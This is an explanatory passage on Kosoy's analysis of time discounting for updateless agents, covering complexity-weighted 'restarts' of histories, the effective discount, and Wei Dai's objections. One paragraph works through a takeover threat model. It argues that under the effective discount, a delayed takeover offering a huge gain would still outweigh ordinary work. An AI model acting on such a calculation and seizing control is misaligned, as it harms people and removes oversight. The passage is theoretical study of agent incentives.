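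Here β is a constant between 0 and 1, so this is an exponential discount. The number of gliders in the region grows at most as t², which is slow enough for the discount to keep U bounded.

Kosoy then changes the agent so that it no longer assumes it lives in the Game of Life. She chooses a fixed way to read any binary string as a history of the grid, whether or not that history obeys the game's rules. The new utility function counts gliders among the cells that obey the rules and subtracts a penalty for cells that break them.

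An agent in our universe could then care about a Game of Life running on somebody's computer. A short program can extract the states of the cells from a description of our universe and print them as a separate history. That history is also a possible universe, and its prior probability is lower than our universe's only by a factor that depends on the length of the extraction program.

### Every moment is the first moment of some universe

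Skipping the opening of a history is an especially simple kind of extraction. Suppose one program generates a history, and a second program runs the first, discards everything before step s and prints the rest. The printed history obeys the same rules as the original, so the utility function evaluates it the same way, with step s as step 0. The second program is longer by K(s), the number of bits needed to specify s, plus a fixed number of bits for the skipping instruction. In the Game of Life, it may also have to specify the patch of the grid where the new history starts. Ignoring those last two additions, the second program's prior probability is 2^−K(s) times that of the first.

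An event at time t has a weight of β^t in the original history. In the history restarted at s, the same event happens at time t − s and has a weight of β^(t−s). Adding up all the restarts gives:

effective weight of t = Σ 2^(−K(s)) · β^(t−s), for s from 0 to t

Mathematicians call this kind of blend a convolution. The restart at t itself contributes 2^−K(t), however small β^t is.

An agent can influence a restarted history even if the agent never appears in it. The program has to compute the skipped steps, including the agent's decision, to produce what comes next, so its output depends on that decision. An updateless agent counts this influence when it chooses its policy.

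The table shows the result for β = 0.99. The bit counts are illustrative, and the second bit count for 10^100 assumes that no short formula describes the step.

| Time step t | Written weight, 0.99^t | Bits to describe t | Weight from the restart at t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.000043 | 17 | 0.0000076 |
| One million | 10^−4365 | 29 | 2 × 10^−9 |
| 10^100 | 10^(−4.4 × 10^97) | 50 | 9 × 10^−16 |
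| A typical step near 10^100 | 10^(−4.4 × 10^97) | 350 | 4 × 10^−106 |

The discount written into the utility function matters up to about a thousand steps. At step 10^100 it has practically no effect, and the agent would give up one unit now to gain about 10^15 units then. Because step 10^100 is simple to describe, the agent gives it about 10^90 times as much weight as a typical step near it.

Typical steps still matter collectively because there are so many of them. About 10^100 steps have numbers that, like 10^100 itself, are 333 binary digits long, and the restarts at these steps have a combined weight of about four millionths. An improvement lasting throughout that era would therefore count for about four millionths as much as the same improvement over the first few hundred steps.

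### How slowly the effective discount falls

Kosoy thinks that 2^−K(t) falls more slowly than any computable function with a finite total. A standard argument from coding theory supports this, up to a constant factor. If the computable weights f(t) add up to at most 1, we can build a code that gives shorter names to numbers with larger weights, with the name of t taking about log₂(1/f(t)) bits. The shortest description of t can't be much longer than this name, so 2^−K(t) can't be much smaller than f(t). The argument applies to the power discount t^(−β) for any β above 1.

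The discount written into the utility function then mainly determines how long the agent's interest lasts after each restart. Kosoy says in a comment that changing β shifts the balance between short-term and long-term goals, but that the effect is not very strong once the agent considers every universe. Even if the utility function gave no weight to anything after the first hundred steps, the agent would still care about the hundred steps that follow step 10^100.

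This would remove much of the protection of a steep discount. With a half-life of one second, a takeover had to succeed within 100 seconds to be worthwhile. Six months is about 16 million seconds, which takes roughly 33 bits to describe, so under the effective discount a six-month delay divides the 10^30-fold gain by only about 10^10. If the bound on utility allows such a gain, the takeover would still be worth 10^20 times as much as the ordinary work.

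A slow discount can also make an agent wait forever, as it did for the hyperbolic agent whose resources kept growing. Kosoy discusses a simple version of this problem, in which an agent gets one unit of utility if it ever presses a button. It can always press later without losing anything, so it may never press. She blames the utility function. The later the press comes, the longer the history matches the one in which the agent never presses, yet the utility stays at 1 for any press, however late, and drops to 0 if there is none. Kosoy requires utility functions to be upper semicontinuous, which rules out such a drop. Multiplying the utility of a press at time t by β^t satisfies this condition.

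The restarts don't bring the problem back, because their factors 2^−K(s) add up to at most 1 and each restarted history can contain only a bounded amount of utility. So for any gain today, there is a time after which everything that happens is worth less in total than that gain. That time may be extremely far off, since any time the agent can describe in 50 bits still has a weight of at least 2^−50.

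### No symmetry to preserve

Kosoy also questions a common reason for choosing an exponential discount, the idea behind stationarity that a discount should treat every moment as a possible starting point, so that shifting everything in time changes nothing. In her framework each history has a first moment, so this symmetry doesn't exist at the fundamental level. She says this weakens the motivation for an exponential discount but doesn't rule it out.

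A plateau that ends 1,000 steps after the first moment and a time-symmetric function that peaks at step 1,000 would fit the framework equally well. The restarts would copy either shape to later times, so an agent with the symmetric function would also care a little about what happens 1,000 steps after step 10^100.

### Why late times here, and early times before?

An exponential discounter that measures time from a common calendar date may act as if it had been created extremely early, whereas Kosoy's agent gives unexpected importance to late times. In both cases the prior shrinks more slowly than the discount, but the two agents start discounting from different points.

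Suppose an agent discounts from 2030 at 1% a year and is unsure when it was created. If it assigns probability 2^−K(n) to having been created n years before 2030, where K(n) is the Kolmogorov complexity of n, then a date one million years before 2030 has a probability of about 2 × 10^−9 and a weight of about 10^4343. Their product is about 10^4334. A complexity-based prior makes the earlier problem worse, because it never falls fast enough to offset the exponential growth of the weights towards the past.

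Kosoy's agent measures time from the first moment of each history, so no weight exceeds 1. The prior allows programs that cut off the opening of a history, which moves later events towards the start and raises their weight. It also allows programs that add an opening, which lowers the weight of the events after it, but only cutting makes a large difference.

The same reasoning reduces the incentive to travel back in time. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the agent whose weights run back to the big bang would give up its work for a 10^−630,000,000 chance of reaching it. If the agent also counts a history that starts today, today's weight is at least 2^−K(13.7 billion). Describing that number of years takes about 44 bits, so the agent would need a chance of roughly one in 18 trillion. It would still accept very poor odds, but ordinary evidence against time travel could now dissuade it.

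### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, asked why an agent should care more about times that are easy to describe. In a universe that lasts forever, he saw no reason to prefer the period 3^^^3 seconds after the beginning to a random period about as remote. (3^^^3 is far too large to write out in digits, but the notation takes only five characters.) He suggested that complexity may only limit how much a finite being can care about different parts of reality, not determine how much it should. The Solomonoff prior seemed plausible to him in this role only because there was no good alternative.

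Kosoy replied that other universes or processes may "simulate" many copies of each universe. More of these processes would start from a place that is easy to locate, so more copies of that place would exist. She pictured all of reality as the output of a universal computer fed with random bits, where easily described segments often appear at the beginning. She also defended some penalty for remote places, arguing that without one, Boltzmann brains (minds that form by chance fluctuations) would dominate the agent's utility.

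Dai agreed that the proposal makes more sense if reality is literally like this, but he asked how anyone could know that, or know which computer is running. He also asked why only the printed output should count. To print the segment that starts after 3^^^3 seconds, the computer must first compute those 3^^^3 seconds. If the agent also cared about what happens in the unprinted computation, the easily described segment would be a tiny part of what the program contains, and the agent would care much less about it.

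This objection challenges the central step of the derivation. The restart at 10^100 gets a large weight only because the agent ignores the 10^100 steps that precede it inside the computer. If the agent counted those steps at their original times, the second program would mostly duplicate the first, and the event at 10^100 would keep its tiny written weight. Kosoy's reply addressed the choice of computer but not the hidden steps.

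On the choice of computer, she suggested that only the product of the prior and the utility function has meaning. We can then describe a change of computer as a change in what the agent values. If any bounded utility function is allowed, the prior fixes only how the product behaves in the long run. But a computable utility function, she said, can't remove the extra value of "easily definable places".

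A designer might try to remove it by giving value only to histories that begin with one specified pattern. A program could still print that pattern and then jump to step 10^100, breaking the rules for a single step. Kosoy's glider maximiser would subtract some value for that step and value the rest of the history as usual.

Kosoy thought that the way histories are encoded hardly matters, because it changes probabilities only by a limited factor. When another commenter noted that this factor could be large, Kosoy replied that the choice of computer makes a similar difference, which becomes negligible for agents with a lot of evidence. The commenter objected that this works for prediction, where a poor choice causes only a limited number of errors, but that here the factor applies to utilities, which evidence can't correct in the same way. Kosoy answered with three encodings of the Game of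 Life and argued that the agent's actions would affect the number of gliders in much the same way under each. She later agreed that the prior depends on the encoding, but only as strongly as on the choice of computer. That dependence could still greatly change the weight of step 10^100, which would rise from about 10^−15 to one half if a computer had a one-bit instruction for skipping 10^100 steps.

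The result also depends on a prior that does not penalize running time. If the agent instead divides each program's weight by the number of steps it runs before it starts to print, the weight of the restart at 10^100 falls to about 10^−115. This removes most of the agent's interest in that time, although the weight is still vastly larger than the one the designer specified.

### An agent that updates on its evidence

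An ordinary agent discards universes that its observations exclude. If it is alive today, it discards histories that begin at step 10^100, because its observations never occur in them. It keeps histories that begin before the present, including one that began five minutes ago with all its records already in place. At time T, it therefore adds up only the restarts from 0 to T. The weight it gives to an event after a further delay of d is:

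Σ 2^(−K(s)) · β^(T+d−s) = β^d · Σ 2^(−K(s)) · β^(T−s), for s from 0 to T

The sum on the right doesn't depend on d, so it multiplies every future event equally and doesn't affect the agent's choices between them. The agent therefore still follows the exponential discount written into its utility function, and a steep discount makes it as short-sighted as its designer intended.

Other shapes don't survive as well. Suppose an agent discounts hyperbolically from the first moment of the history. At each new moment, it also has to consider the possibility that the history began just then, in which case it measures delays from the present. It therefore behaves partly like a hyperbolic discounter that always measures delays from the present, and it may abandon its plans. An exponential discounter avoids this because its choices don't depend on the starting point. An updateless agent avoids it with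 any shape because it took all the possible starting points into account from the beginning.

An updateless agent can still learn from observations. In the sequel, *The Role of Physics in UDT* (Squark, 2015), Kosoy has the agent choose a policy that maps observations to actions. Once its observations support a theory of physics, it can treat universes where the theory fails as contributing a constant, and concentrate on the rest. But it still has to sum over many low-computation programs that convert one description of the universe into another, giving shorter programs more weight. Skipping the first s steps is one way to convert a description, so the restarts could remain in the sum after the agent has learned its physics. Kosoy's approximation requires programs that need little computation, though, and skipping 10^100 steps may need too much.

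Kosoy's later work includes an updating rule that keeps earlier and later plans in agreement. In AXRP's episode *14* (2022), a podcast interview with Kosoy, the host gives the example of someone who decides today what to do tomorrow if the sun is shining and, if it does shine, still wants to do it. Kosoy credits an earlier paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler with an equivalent rule. An agent that updated this way would presumably keep valuing histories that begin long after its own time if its original plan had valued them.
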